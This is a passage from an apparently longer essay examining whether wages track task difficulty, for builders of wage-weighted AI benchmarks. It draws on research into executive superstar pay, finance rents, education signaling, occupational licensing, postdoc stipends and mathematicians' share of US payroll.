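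Gabaix and Landier then used actual pay and firm values to infer how much chief executives differ in talent. In 2004, median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million, and the 250th-largest firm was worth about $25 billion, both in year-2000 dollars. If that firm could have the best chief executive in the economy for a year at no extra salary, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million. But in the model the best executive earns 530% more than the 250th, a difference of about $44 million, so the firm is better off keeping the executive it has.

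If both executives worked the same hours, an hour of the best one's time would have 6.3 times the wage weight of the other's. Autor (2026) makes the general point in *Superstars & Mediocrities* that wages in such models need not be proportional to skill.

The weights would also move with the stock market. Between 1980 and 2003, chief executives' pay and the value of large American firms both rose about sixfold after inflation. In the model, the growth of firms can account for the entire rise in pay. An hour a chief executive spent writing a memo would have cost about six times as much in 2003 as in 1980, even if memos had become no harder to write.

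The 0.016% figure isn't independent evidence about talent, because Gabaix and Landier inferred it from pay by assuming that more talented executives run larger firms. It also reflects the talent the market expects executives to have, and they think the actual differences in talent are larger.

Economists disagree about how much more talented superstars are than other performers. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) contrasts Rosen's view that stars are more talented with his own theory that people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the artist with others, so one of several equally talented performers can become a star by chance. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that superstar incomes can also arise when differences in quality are large. The same incomes could therefore come from a small difference in talent, a large one or no difference at all.

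### Television and entertainers' pay

Economists can test the superstar theory without measuring talent by studying a market that suddenly grows. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) uses the spread of American television. Successful entertainers had typically performed for a few hundred people at a time. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local performers an audience roughly ten times as large.

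Koenig compared 722 local labor markets using census data from 1940 to 1970. A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers whose pay put them in the top 1% of American earners, from a base of about 4%. The gains were smaller just below the top, and the share of entertainers with middling pay shrank. In places that could receive a television signal, entertainer employment fell by about 13%, presumably because people could watch better performers at home.

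The history of the television rollout makes it unlikely that stations simply opened where top entertainers' pay was about to rise anyway. In 1948 regulators found an error in the model they used to prevent interference, and they stopped issuing licenses for four years. Places that narrowly missed out on a station because of the freeze saw no similar rise in top pay. The effect also disappeared after 1956, when the videotape recorder made local filming unnecessary.

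One of the local stars was Korla Pandit, an organist with his own show on a Los Angeles station. He tried and failed to become famous nationally, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at events such as mall openings. This is most likely because the way television reached its viewers had changed, since nothing suggests that he had become a worse organist.

Koenig also looked up stars of 1950 television in the 1940 census. Roughly 60% of them had been in the top tenth of the wage distribution before television arrived, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth. Television seems to have widened the gaps in pay without greatly changing who earned the most. The census doesn't show whether the top earners were also the most talented.

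### Rents in executive pay

Critics of executive pay attribute much of it to rents, arguing that weak boards let managers take more than a competitive market would give them. Gabaix and Landier found that large firms with worse governance paid more, but a deterioration of two standard deviations went with a rise of only 11.4%. They caution that their governance index is imprecise, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

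Rents at a few firms can also spread to the rest. In the model, if a tenth of firms want to pay twice as much as other firms of the same size, competition for executives roughly doubles the pay of all chief executives. If a tenth want to pay half as much, chief executives' pay falls by only 9%. A minority of careless boards could therefore double the wage weight of executive work across the economy.

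The model fits some periods and countries poorly. American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, although large firms grew. In Japan, firm values rose steeply during the 1980s without a similar rise in pay. Gabaix and Landier suggest that social norms, unions or a habit of promoting from within may have held pay down.

Naked Capitalism's *New Study Debunks Myth That Exorbitant CEO Pay Results from “Talent”* (2015) quotes research that compared chief executives with the top 0.1% of wage earners. Chief executives earned 3.18 times as much as this group between 1947 and 1979, and 5.84 times as much in 2013. The researchers treat the increase as evidence of rents, arguing that a general race for talent would have raised both groups' pay. But the growth of large firms could also have produced the increase, by making a chief executive's work more valuable without doing the same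 for other top earners, such as surgeons. A benchmark builder doesn't need to settle this dispute, because neither rents nor larger firms make an executive's tasks more demanding.

### Test scores of top earners

The superstar model assumes that better-paid executives are at least slightly more able. Swedish records allow a more direct check on whether top earners in general are more able, because almost all young men used to take a cognitive test when they enlisted for military service. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched the scores of 59,387 men tested at 18 or 19 with their pay over 11 years around age 40.

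Average ability rose clearly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it leveled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than roughly 84% of people if scores are normally distributed. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them. They earned twice the average wage of the next 2%, according to Wealth Professional's *There is an income level at which intelligence plateaus*.

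Luck could produce this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which early success makes later success more likely. Extremely able people are rare and luck can't improve their results by much, so lucky people from the larger group of moderately able people can outnumber them at the very top.

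For example, imagine 100 exceptionally able people and 10,000 moderately able ones. Ability alone earns all of the first group and 5% of the second a salary of €100,000. Luck then raises the pay of one person in every hundred to €200,000, whatever their ability and previous salary. The €200,000 group contains one exceptionally able person and 100 moderately able ones. Among those still on €100,000, 99 out of 594 are exceptionally able, or one in six. Ranking people by pay is therefore misleading at the top, though informative lower down.

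The test may have been too coarse to separate the ablest men. It gives scores from 1 to 9. On the similar Norwegian scale, a 9 covers everyone above the 96th percentile, according to *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*. But the Swedish top earners averaged only a little over 7, so many of them were below the ceiling. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) found no leveling off in Finland, whose military also uses a nine-point scale. Replacing that scale with much finer scores barely changed the Finnish results.

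Finland's results make it risky to generalize from Sweden. The relationship between pay and ability looks very similar in the two countries for the lower 90% of earners, but in Finland it becomes steeper above that. Finnish men at the 80th percentile of pay averaged the 60th percentile on the test, those at the 90th averaged the 68th, and the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), average ability rose fastest at the top of the pay distribution in both countries, and almost no top earners had very low scores.

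Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the countries may draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) notes that the top 1% of the Swedish sample is only about 590 men. The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger, and together they make it doubtful that ability generally stops rising with pay near the top.

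However, the Finnish data in Terviö's study reveal little about pay differences *within* the top 1%. Every wage in the top percentile is set to that percentile's median for the year, so a bank's chief executive appears to earn the same as a well-paid dentist. Pay differs most within this group, and a large multiple would need the most support there.

All three countries' data cover only men, and a test at 18 doesn't measure what people learn later or how well they lead others. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer addressed part of this problem in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), which used Swedish enlistment records for cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population for a combination of the three. Chief executives differed from people in other highly skilled professions mostly in non-cognitive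 ability. Their pay rose steadily with these traits, but the correlations were fairly low. There are also far fewer large companies than men in the top 5%, so most of those men never run one.

### Talent and rents in finance

Finance matters for wage weights because it pays well and produces the kind of digital work that benchmarks such as $OneMillion-Bench and APEX-Agents include.

Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef traced American finance pay back to 1909 in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012). After adjusting for education, they found that finance workers earned about the same as other workers until 1990 but 50% more by 2006. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that rents made up 30% to 50% of the pay gap between finance and the rest of the private sector since the late 1990s. If a financial analyst earned $100 an hour and the average worker in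 the rest of the private sector earned $60, $12 to $20 of the analyst's hourly pay would be rent.

This kind of estimate depends on how well the data measure skill, and education is only a rough measure. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg used better measures, from Swedish data on cognitive and non-cognitive ability, along with American data. They found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, either on average or at the top, while relative pay surged. Changes in the mix of workers or in the reward for talent couldn't explain the surge, so they concluded that finance workers were capturing rising rents.

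Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée reached a more favorable conclusion in *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium* (2019). They studied graduates of French engineering schools, which select students by competitive examination, so the school a graduate attended is an indication of talent. The wage return to talent was significantly higher in finance than in other sectors and had risen faster since the 1980s.

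Some of these findings are compatible, because finance can pay its ablest people much more than its average ones without attracting abler people than it used to. But the two studies disagree about whether a rising reward for talent helps explain the growth in finance pay, possibly because French engineering graduates aren't typical of finance workers.

Célérier and Vallée's explanation is a version of the superstar model. Talented people in finance handle larger projects, which makes a small advantage in skill worth a lot of money. If this is right, pay may be a reasonable guide to who is more able *within* finance. But a banker may earn much more per hour than an equally able engineer in manufacturing even if the banker's spreadsheets are no harder to make.

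### Order, medians and totals

Pay rank may therefore carry some information about ability even where the size of pay differences does not. Gabaix and Landier's model assumes that pay rank matches talent rank perfectly, yet a talent gap worth 0.016% of a firm's value goes with a pay gap of 530%. In the Finnish and Norwegian data, higher pay goes with higher ability on average, up to the top percentile. But a price-weighted score uses the size of pay differences. Pay rank is also less reliable between sectors, since a rent can put a banker ahead of a more able engineer.

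Superstar pay affects a benchmark more when its builder uses mean pay than when they use median pay. If nine consultants earn $50 an hour and a tenth earns $1,000, their median pay is $50 and their mean is $145. Doubling the tenth consultant's rate raises the mean to $245 and leaves the median unchanged.

GDPval prices its tasks using national median wages, which avoids most of the problem because the median worker in a large occupation such as law is far from the top of the pay scale. Top pay has more effect on GDPval's choice of occupations, which is based on total wages and so includes the highest salaries. But much top pay comes as bonuses and partners' profits, which the official wage survey largely leaves out.

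Using median pay instead of mean pay doesn't help when nearly everyone in the group earns superstar pay. Gabaix and Landier's formula implies that chief executives' mean pay at the 500 largest firms is only about 18% above the median, so switching to the median would remove little of the effect of firm size. If all these firms doubled in value, median pay would double too.

Benchmarks that use actual payments are not protected from the effect of individual high earners. A client may pay more for a famous designer, or because a lot of money depends on the result, and the full amount becomes the task price. So far this is mostly a theoretical concern for the Remote Labor Index, where the average hourly rate is low. $OneMillion-Bench is more exposed because its American wages draw partly on industry reports about highly paid roles. The Iceberg Index weights occupations by their total wages,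 so a raise for an occupation's best-paid members increases the weight of everyone's work in it.

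## Credentials, signaling and licenses

Many of the people whose pay enters a wage-weighted benchmark hold degrees or licenses, which can raise pay without making the work harder. A degree can do this by showing employers how able someone already was, which economists call signaling. A license can do it by keeping other people out of the occupation.

### How a degree that teaches nothing can raise pay

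The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signaling in "Job Market Signaling" (1973). The theory assumes that employers can't see how able applicants are, and that more able people find it easier to get a credential.

Suppose half of all applicants would produce work worth $50 an hour and the other half $30. Employers who can't tell them apart pay everyone the average, $40. A college then offers a degree that teaches nothing useful. Spread over a career, the fees, time and effort come to $12 per hour worked for the more productive applicants and $25 for the others, because they need longer to pass.

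If employers pay graduates $50 and everyone else $30, the degree adds $20 an hour. That is worth a cost of $12 but not a cost of $25, so only the abler applicants enroll. Employers find that graduates really do produce $50 an hour, and they have no reason to change what they pay. In general, a credential separates the two groups when

cost to the abler group < pay advantage < cost to the other group

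After the cost of the degree, graduates are left with $38 an hour, less than the $40 they would earn if degrees didn't exist. But none of them can gain by skipping college, because employers would then pay them $30.

The degree also changes wage weights. An hour of an abler worker's time used to count the same as anyone else's and now counts 67% more, although nobody's work has changed. This may improve the weights for tasks the abler group does better. But an hour the graduate spends formatting a report also counts 67% more, even if both groups are equally good at it.

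Part of a graduate's wage pays for the information a degree gives about the worker. An AI model doesn't need a degree to supply this information. Few job applicants would agree to review fifty contracts for free, but a law firm can run a model on fifty old contracts and compare the results with what its lawyers wrote. Another copy of the same model will have the same abilities.

### How much of the return to education is signaling

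Real schools teach useful things, so signaling can account for only part of the extra pay that comes with education. One way to isolate that part is to compare people with similar knowledge, only some of whom have a credential. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, did this using the exit exams that students in Florida and Texas had to pass to graduate. Students who barely pass know about as much as students who barely fail, but only those who pass get the diploma. If those who pass later earn more, the diploma itself must be the reason.

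The comparison covers students who had already failed at least once and took the exam again at the end of twelfth grade. Clark (2010), in *School qualifications*, reports their total earnings over the six years after high school and describes the advantage of passing as small at best. In the 2010 version of the study, Martorell and Clark could rule out a diploma effect of 8% in each state, and of more than 5% or 6% in the two combined. An effect just under those limits would still matter to a worker, but it would be smaller than the estimates from earlier studies, which compared people with and without diplomas. The result concerns students on the edge of failing high school, so it is weak evidence about the degrees that banks and law firms ask for.

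Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, studied years of schooling instead of diplomas. They used Norwegian laws that kept some children in school longer than others, depending on where and when they grew up. Suppose Kari stays an extra year only because of such a law. An employer who doesn't know about the law will assume she chose to stay, as abler pupils tend to do, and will pay her for that supposed ability as well as for what she learned. Her raise is the private return to the year. An employer who knows about the law will pay her only for what she learned. This smaller raise is the social return, because it matches how much more she can produce.

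Aryal and his coauthors assumed that employers in central municipalities knew about the laws and those in outlying ones did not. They estimated a private return of 7.9%, with about 5.5 percentage points (70%) coming from higher productivity and 2.4 (30%) from signaling. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much of education is signaling?* (2019), had lower returns but the same split. If employers in central areas knew less about the laws than assumed, the true signaling share would be higher.

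*Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable* (Huntington-Klein, 2018) reports that the economist Bryan Caplan puts signaling's share of the return to education at 80%, or 50% on conservative assumptions. Caplan relies on a review of "sheepskin effects", the finding that pay rises much more for the year in which a student graduates than for the years before. This is hard to explain if each year teaches a similar amount. In *A Brief Letter on Signaling*, published in his newsletter Bet On It, he also argues that students spend much of their time on subjects irrelevant to almost every job. He concedes in another post, *Labor Economists vs. Signaling*, that very few labor economists who specialize in education would accept anything like his 80%.

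Fabian Lange, who co-wrote the Norwegian study, had earlier estimated how quickly employers discover what new workers can do. If they discover it within a few years, a misleading degree can't raise pay for long. He concluded from this in 2007 that signaling explains at most 10% of the return to education, or at most 45% on the assumptions most favorable to signaling. Huntington-Klein points out that even the higher limit is incompatible with a minimum of 50%.

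Huntington-Klein thinks more data won't settle the matter. Researchers can show that the signaling share is neither zero nor 100%, but he argues that each kind of evidence for a figure in between fits both explanations:

- Sheepskin effects can arise from learning. Huntington-Klein simulated students who all start with the same ability and learn random amounts each year, with the weakest tenth failing. The second and third years raised pay by about 30% each and the graduation year by much more, because only people who had learned a lot were left to graduate.
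- Lasting pay differences can arise from signaling. A graduate who gets a good first job because of a degree gains experience there, and may end up more productive than an equally able person who never got the chance.
- Pay can also fall for either reason when a school teaches less. A leading economics and business program in Colombia cut its required courses, and graduates' early pay suffered. They may have been worse at their jobs, but top employers also used written exams that covered the dropped material.

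This is a good argument against trusting any single percentage, though it doesn't make all percentages equally likely. The evidence from the exit exams and the Norwegian laws comes closer to separating the two explanations than sheepskin effects do, and both sources suggest that signaling accounts for less than half of the return.

Pay can also understate skill, because employers don't pay for skill they can't observe. Graetz used American survey data to estimate the noise in what employers observe, and found enough to push the private return to skill below the social return.

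The dispute affects wage weights less than you might expect from a range of 10% to 80%. If each year of college raised pay by the Norwegian estimate of 7.9%, four years would raise it by 36%. The last column shows how much higher a graduate's pay would be than if college raised it through learning alone.

| Estimate | Signaling share | Extra pay from signaling |
|---|---|---|
| Lange, preferred maximum | 10% | 3% |
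| Aryal and colleagues | 30% | 9% |
| Lange, most generous maximum | 45% | 14% |
| Caplan, conservative | 50% | 16% |
| Caplan, preferred | 80% | 27% |

Even 27% is much smaller than the fourfold gap between healthcare and natural science rates in the American half of $OneMillion-Bench, and people in both fields usually have advanced degrees.

### The worker and the task

A defender of wage weights can reply that a signal of ability is still correlated with ability. In Spence's model, pay follows ability only because of signaling. Everyone earns $40 before the degree exists, and afterward everyone in the more able group earns more than everyone in the less able group. If Caplan is right, high pay can still be evidence that people were able before college, even if it may reflect little of what they learned there.

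The reply works for the link between pay and the *worker*, but a benchmark gives an AI system the worker's task, and signaling weakens the link between pay and the task much more. Suppose two insurers process identical claims, and only one requires a degree. That insurer will probably attract more capable staff and pay them more, so its claims will get more weight without being any harder. Employers have little reason to pay for ability that a job never uses, so the hardest tasks in a graduate's week probably do require that ability. But a wage covers all of a job's tasks, so the easy ones get the same hourly rate.

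### When AI writes the application

Freelance marketplaces can show what happens to pay when a signal stops working. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Freelancers applied with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they were tailored to the job, and used click data to estimate how long each took to write.

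Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. The average proposal took a minute and a half to write, but freelancers who spent longer wrote better-tailored ones and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The proposal therefore worked like the degree in Spence's model. Galdin and Silbert estimate that its score had a correlation of 0.55 with the freelancer's ability.

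In April 2023 the site introduced an AI tool for writing proposals. By the last months of the study, the value of a better proposal had fallen to $14.85. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, the ones that took longer to write scored lower. A high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would do the job well.

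Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when they had to compete mainly on price. In the actual data, the average winning bid fell from $113.24 to $107.98. This is close to the simulated drop, but the number of applications per job also more than doubled, which could have lowered prices by itself.

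Other researchers have found different effects on hiring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site and found that applicants' access to the tool made employers more likely to contact them, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. *Labor market signals* (Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models helped weaker applicants write better letters, but they didn't get more interviews as a result. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI could reveal skill more clearly under some conditions.

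A 5% fall in prices would hardly matter to a benchmark weighted by freelance prices, since a $200 project would become a $190 one. The weaker connection between price and ability matters more. Freelancers who could prove their ability could charge more and still get hired, so a high price was partly a sign of a good freelancer. When they can't prove it, price is a weaker sign of ability. The Remote Labor Index probably includes some prices from before ChatGPT and some from after.

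### Licenses

A license gives someone the legal right to do a job, so it can raise pay even when employers already know how able each worker is. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* explains that the requirement raises wages by shrinking the supply of workers.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, measured the effects of licensing on wages, hours and employment by comparing states with different rules, such as Minnesota, which licenses dental assistants, and Wisconsin, which doesn't. Using survey data from 2015 to 2018, they compared the share of licensed workers in each occupation and state with the share in the same occupation elsewhere and in other occupations in the same state. Licensing an entire occupation raised hourly wages by 15% and weekly hours by 3%, and reduced employment by 29%. They think these estimates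 are probably a little too large, because some people misreport their license status.

If a dental assistant in each state fills in the same insurance form, the one in Minnesota would therefore get about 15% more weight. The 15% is not all rent, because the higher wages covered only about 60% of what the required training cost workers. Customers were also willing to pay more for licensed workers, enough to offset about 80% of the price increase, so some of the premium may reflect better work.

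GDPval includes several licensed occupations, such as registered nurses, lawyers and pharmacists. Like extra pay for physical conditions, a license premium raises the price that Patwardhan and colleagues assign to every task in the occupation, including tasks that don't legally require a license. With a premium of 15%, a nursing task priced at $230 would be priced at $200 without it.

The true premium for nurses and lawyers could be quite different. Every state licenses both occupations, so there are no unlicensed states to compare, and Kleiner and Soltas call their main findings uninformative about lawyers. Extrapolating from the occupations they could study, they estimated that a license raises what customers will pay by 50% in occupations that every state licenses and has no effect on it in occupations that no state licenses. Quality may therefore explain more of the premium for a nurse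 than for a dental assistant.

Licenses are also much more common in some fields than in others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and 59.8% of workers in legal occupations had licenses, compared with only 6.4% in computer and mathematical occupations. If a license raised pay by 15% everywhere, it would add about 11% to average pay in healthcare and 1% in computing. A healthcare task would then get roughly a tenth more weight, relative to a programming task, than it would without licensing.

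If a benchmark builder selects occupations by wage bill, licensing could push an occupation near the cutoff out of the benchmark, even though it raises hourly pay. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates imply that licensing lowers an occupation's total pay because the loss of jobs outweighs the higher wages and longer hours, although their estimate of the drop is imprecise.

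## Pay in science and mathematics

Pay does not closely follow cognitive demand in scientific research, which takes years of training and a great deal of reasoning. Physicists are among the best-paid workers, averaging $171,180 a year according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but a biologist fresh from a doctorate can earn less per hour than the median American worker. Mathematicians outside universities earn good salaries, but there are so few of them that an index weighted by wage bill hardly counts their work.

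### Job offers to the same scientist

Scientists may accept lower pay because they enjoy research. Some companies let their researchers publish and take part in academic science, while others keep them on company projects. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, describes two ways this freedom could affect wages. Researchers may accept less money in exchange for it. But contact with academic science may also give a company earlier access to useful discoveries, and the company may share the resulting profits with its scientists by paying them more.

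Comparing salaries across companies can't show which effect is larger, because companies that allow publishing may also hire better scientists. Helen and Joe's jobs raised the same difficulty. Stern avoided it by asking postdoctoral biologists about all the job offers they had received before choosing one. In outline,

ln(offerᵢⱼ) = αᵢ + γ × scienceⱼ + other factors

where αᵢ is what any employer would pay for scientist i's ability, and scienceⱼ is how far employer j lets its researchers take part in science. Subtracting one of a person's offers from another removes αᵢ. If a company that allows publishing offers a biologist $75,000 and one that forbids it offers the same biologist $100,000, ability can't explain the gap.

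Stern found that γ was negative, so scientists give up pay to do science. Other economists usually cite the discount as about 25%. The discount remained when he left out academic jobs, but he could detect it only by comparing job offers made to the same person.

A 25% discount would cut the wage weight of an hour of the same biologist's work by a quarter. The two jobs may involve different tasks, but nothing suggests that the job with more science is easier. But the evidence comes from young biologists with several job offers, and scientists in other fields may care less about publishing or have fewer companies to choose from.

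### What a postdoc costs

After their doctorate, many scientists take a postdoc, a temporary research job under a senior scientist. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set annual stipends for fiscal 2025 at $62,232 for new postdocs and $28,788 for doctoral students. Many universities use the postdoc figure as a guide for what they pay their own postdocs.

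Over the standard 2,080-hour year, the postdoc stipend comes to $29.92 an hour, almost the same as the $30 in the earlier three-task example. A postdoc who works 50 hours a week earns $23.94 an hour, slightly less than the $24.51 median for all American workers. The doctoral stipend is below the $32,150 that fast food and counter workers earn on average, although doctoral students usually pay no tuition and many universities supplement the stipend.

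Official wage data don't list postdocs as a separate occupation, so a benchmark builder using the data would miss their low pay. If the builder used the median wage for medical scientists, $49.72 an hour, they would value a postdoc's data analysis at 66% more than the postdoc earns. Using the postdoc's actual pay, as the Remote Labor Index does for freelancers, would give the same analysis much less weight.

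The low pay also has lasting effects. *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (Kahn and Ginther, 2017) followed people with American doctorates through national surveys from 1981 to 2013. About 80% started in a postdoc and spent an average of 4.5 of their first eight years in one. Their median salary over the first four years was $44,724 in 2013 dollars, compared with $73,662 for people who went straight into other jobs.

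Ten years after the doctorate, former postdocs still earned about $12,000 a year less than similar people who had not done a postdoc. The table shows the total loss over 15 years, discounted to its present value.

| Sector ten years after the doctorate | Loss over 15 years | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $239,970 | 21% |
| Government and nonprofits | $161,142 | 17% |
| Academic research off the tenure track | $128,297 | 17% |

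Lower ability is unlikely to explain why former postdocs earn less. Graduates of higher-ranked departments were more likely to take a postdoc, as were former research assistants. A difference in aptitude for business doesn't seem to explain it either, because former postdocs should then earn more in academic research jobs, and Kahn and Ginther found that they earned less there too, at least outside the tenure track. Kahn and Ginther caution that some of their estimates are correlations that may not be causal.

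### Training, oversupply and short contracts

One explanation for the low pay is that a postdoc is partly an education. Apprentices accept low wages because they expect their new skills to earn them more later. If this fully explained the low pay, former postdocs should eventually earn more than colleagues who did not do a postdoc. Kahn and Ginther found that the two groups' salaries converged within each sector between 8 and 15 years after the doctorate, with no sign that former postdocs went on to earn more.

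The result depends on how economists count the postdoc years, so it is weaker evidence against the training explanation than it looks. Ten years after the doctorate, someone who spent 4.5 years as a postdoc has only 5.5 years of experience in an ordinary job. Later research found a similar salary penalty when it counted the postdoc as work experience, at 6% in academia and 21% in industry. When it counted the postdoc as schooling, most of the penalty disappeared, and people who stayed in academia earned about 10% more. Postdocs seem to learn things that universities pay for, but industry pays little or nothing extra for the same training, and postdocs go through years of low income whichever sector they enter.

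Stephanie Cheng, an economist at Harvard, studied postdocs across science and engineering. She found that doing a postdoc doesn't significantly improve someone's chances of a tenure-track job, but does improve their chances of a permanent job at a research-intensive university. It also costs them about $3,700 in average lifetime earnings, apparently per year.

Science also has too few permanent jobs for the people competing for them. Between 1981 and 2013, tenured and tenure-track research jobs in biomedicine grew by 150%, while the number of people with American doctorates in the field grew by 278%. Kahn and Ginther report that 27.4% of employed former postdocs had one of these jobs ten years after the doctorate, and that the share fell to about 21% for the most recent graduates. They compare the system to a tournament in which people signal their ability and commitment through long hours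 and years of low pay.

The number of academic jobs in science depends heavily on government budgets. Congress doubled the NIH's funding between 1998 and 2003. After the increases stopped, the share of biomedical PhDs in tenured or tenure-track jobs fell from about 30% to about 20% within two years.

Funding was unstable again in 2025. The NIH ended many grants early, and the National Science Foundation at first offered 1,000 new graduate fellowships, about half the previous year's number, then added 500 more. The White House proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40% for 2026, but Congress kept it roughly level. Decisions like these can change how much researchers earn and how many have jobs without changing how hard it is to design an experiment.

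Short contracts can't by themselves explain postdocs' low pay. Universities commonly appoint postdocs for a year at a time and renew the appointment if the grant money lasts. In 1998 an association of leading research universities recommended a limit of six years in total. Adam Smith argued that insecure work should pay more, as it did for masons, but postdocs get no such premium. Short contracts may still contribute to the low pay, because a postdoc who needs a renewal and a good reference is in a weak position to ask for a raise.

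None of the four explanations implies that postdocs do easy work. The evidence is strongest for taste, because Stern compared offers made to the same person. Nobody has divided the rest of the gap precisely between training, oversupply and contracts. The division matters to a benchmark builder mainly when the aim is to measure labor cost, because the stipend understates the full cost of the work if training is part of a postdoc's compensation.

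### The value that researchers don't receive

Even a well-paid scientist receives only a small part of what a discovery is worth. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit from new technology as extra profit over roughly the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products, because competitors copied the innovations.

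Nordhaus studied the profits of businesses, which can protect their inventions with patents and secrecy, but a mathematician can't patent a theorem. Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and no salary at the time could have reflected its use in RSA, a method of encrypting messages introduced in 1977.

Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, compared professions by their effects on other people to find out whether taxes could encourage talented people to choose work that benefits society more. In an earlier version of the study, they took estimates of these effects from other economists' research and divided them by what each profession earned in the United States in 2005.

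| Profession | Share of all income | Effect on others, as a share of all income | Effect per dollar earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +$9.28 |
| School teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +$2.28 |
| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | +$0.15 |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | −$0.33 |

The total social value of work is its price plus the value of its effect on others. On these figures, $100 worth of research is worth $1,028 to society and $100 worth of finance is worth $67, but a price-weighted score would count them equally.

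Lockwood and colleagues call these estimates highly uncertain. The research figure is based entirely on what people would pay for the longer lives that medical research has made possible. A much narrower estimate, which counts only the effect of university research on the profits of nearby companies, lowers the benefit per dollar from $9.28 to $1.50. The finance figure treats the extra fees that investors pay for active fund management as pure waste. Neither research figure is an estimate for pure mathematics, whose benefits can take centuries to appear.

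Replacing pay with social value could bring the weights in Hulten's theorem closer to what work is worth to society, but it wouldn't fix the problem with using those weights to measure capability, because socially valuable work isn't always difficult. For example, reminding patients of their appointments is easier than designing a drug, but a drug trial can fail if either job isn't done.

### The payroll of American mathematicians

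The official wage survey defines mathematicians as people who do research in fundamental mathematics or apply mathematical techniques to science, management and other fields, as set out in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. It puts most university mathematicians in a separate occupation for college and university teachers of mathematics. To find each group's share of the national wage bill, multiply its employment by its mean pay and divide by the same product for all occupations. For mathematicians in May 2025, this is

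(2,030 × $129,260) / (155,495,730 × $69,770) ≈ 0.000024

or 0.0024%, about one dollar in every 41,000.

| Occupation | Jobs | Mean annual pay | Wage bill | Share of national wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 2,030 | $129,260 | $0.26 billion | 0.0024% |
| College and university mathematics teachers | 47,670 | $91,550 | $4.4 billion | 0.040% |
| All mathematical science occupations | 432,400 | $119,880 | $51.8 billion | 0.48% |
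| General and operations managers | 3,503,020 | $134,940 | $473 billion | 4.4% |

The third row includes mathematicians along with data scientists, statisticians, actuaries and others who apply mathematics for a living. Even this much larger group accounts for less than half a percent of American pay.

Mathematicians' share of the wage bill is tiny because there are so few of them, not because their pay is low. Their average salary is within 5% of the average for general and operations managers, yet the managers' wage bill is 1,800 times as large. WageDex's *Mathematicians Salary*, which compiles the official data, shows that the median mathematician earns more than the median worker in 92% of occupations. A benchmark builder who chose the best-paid tenth of occupations by hourly rate would therefore probably include mathematicians or come close, while one who chose by wage bill would reach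 them only very far down the list.

The weight can also shrink while individual pay rises. WageDex reports that the median salary rose from $111,110 in 2015 to $126,710 in 2025, without adjusting for inflation, while the number of jobs fell from 3,170 to 2,030. Part of the fall in jobs may come from a change in how the government classifies occupations. Whatever the cause, the fall does not show whether mathematics became easier.

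University teachers are a better example of a low hourly rate. Those in mathematics earn an average of $91,550, compared with $138,850 in economics and $144,770 in law. Economists and lawyers can earn a lot outside universities, so universities have to pay more to keep them. Many mathematics teachers work at community colleges or teach introductory courses, which also lowers the average. It would be hard to argue that economics, which pays 52% more than mathematics, also demands 52% more reasoning.

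### The mathematics of 2026

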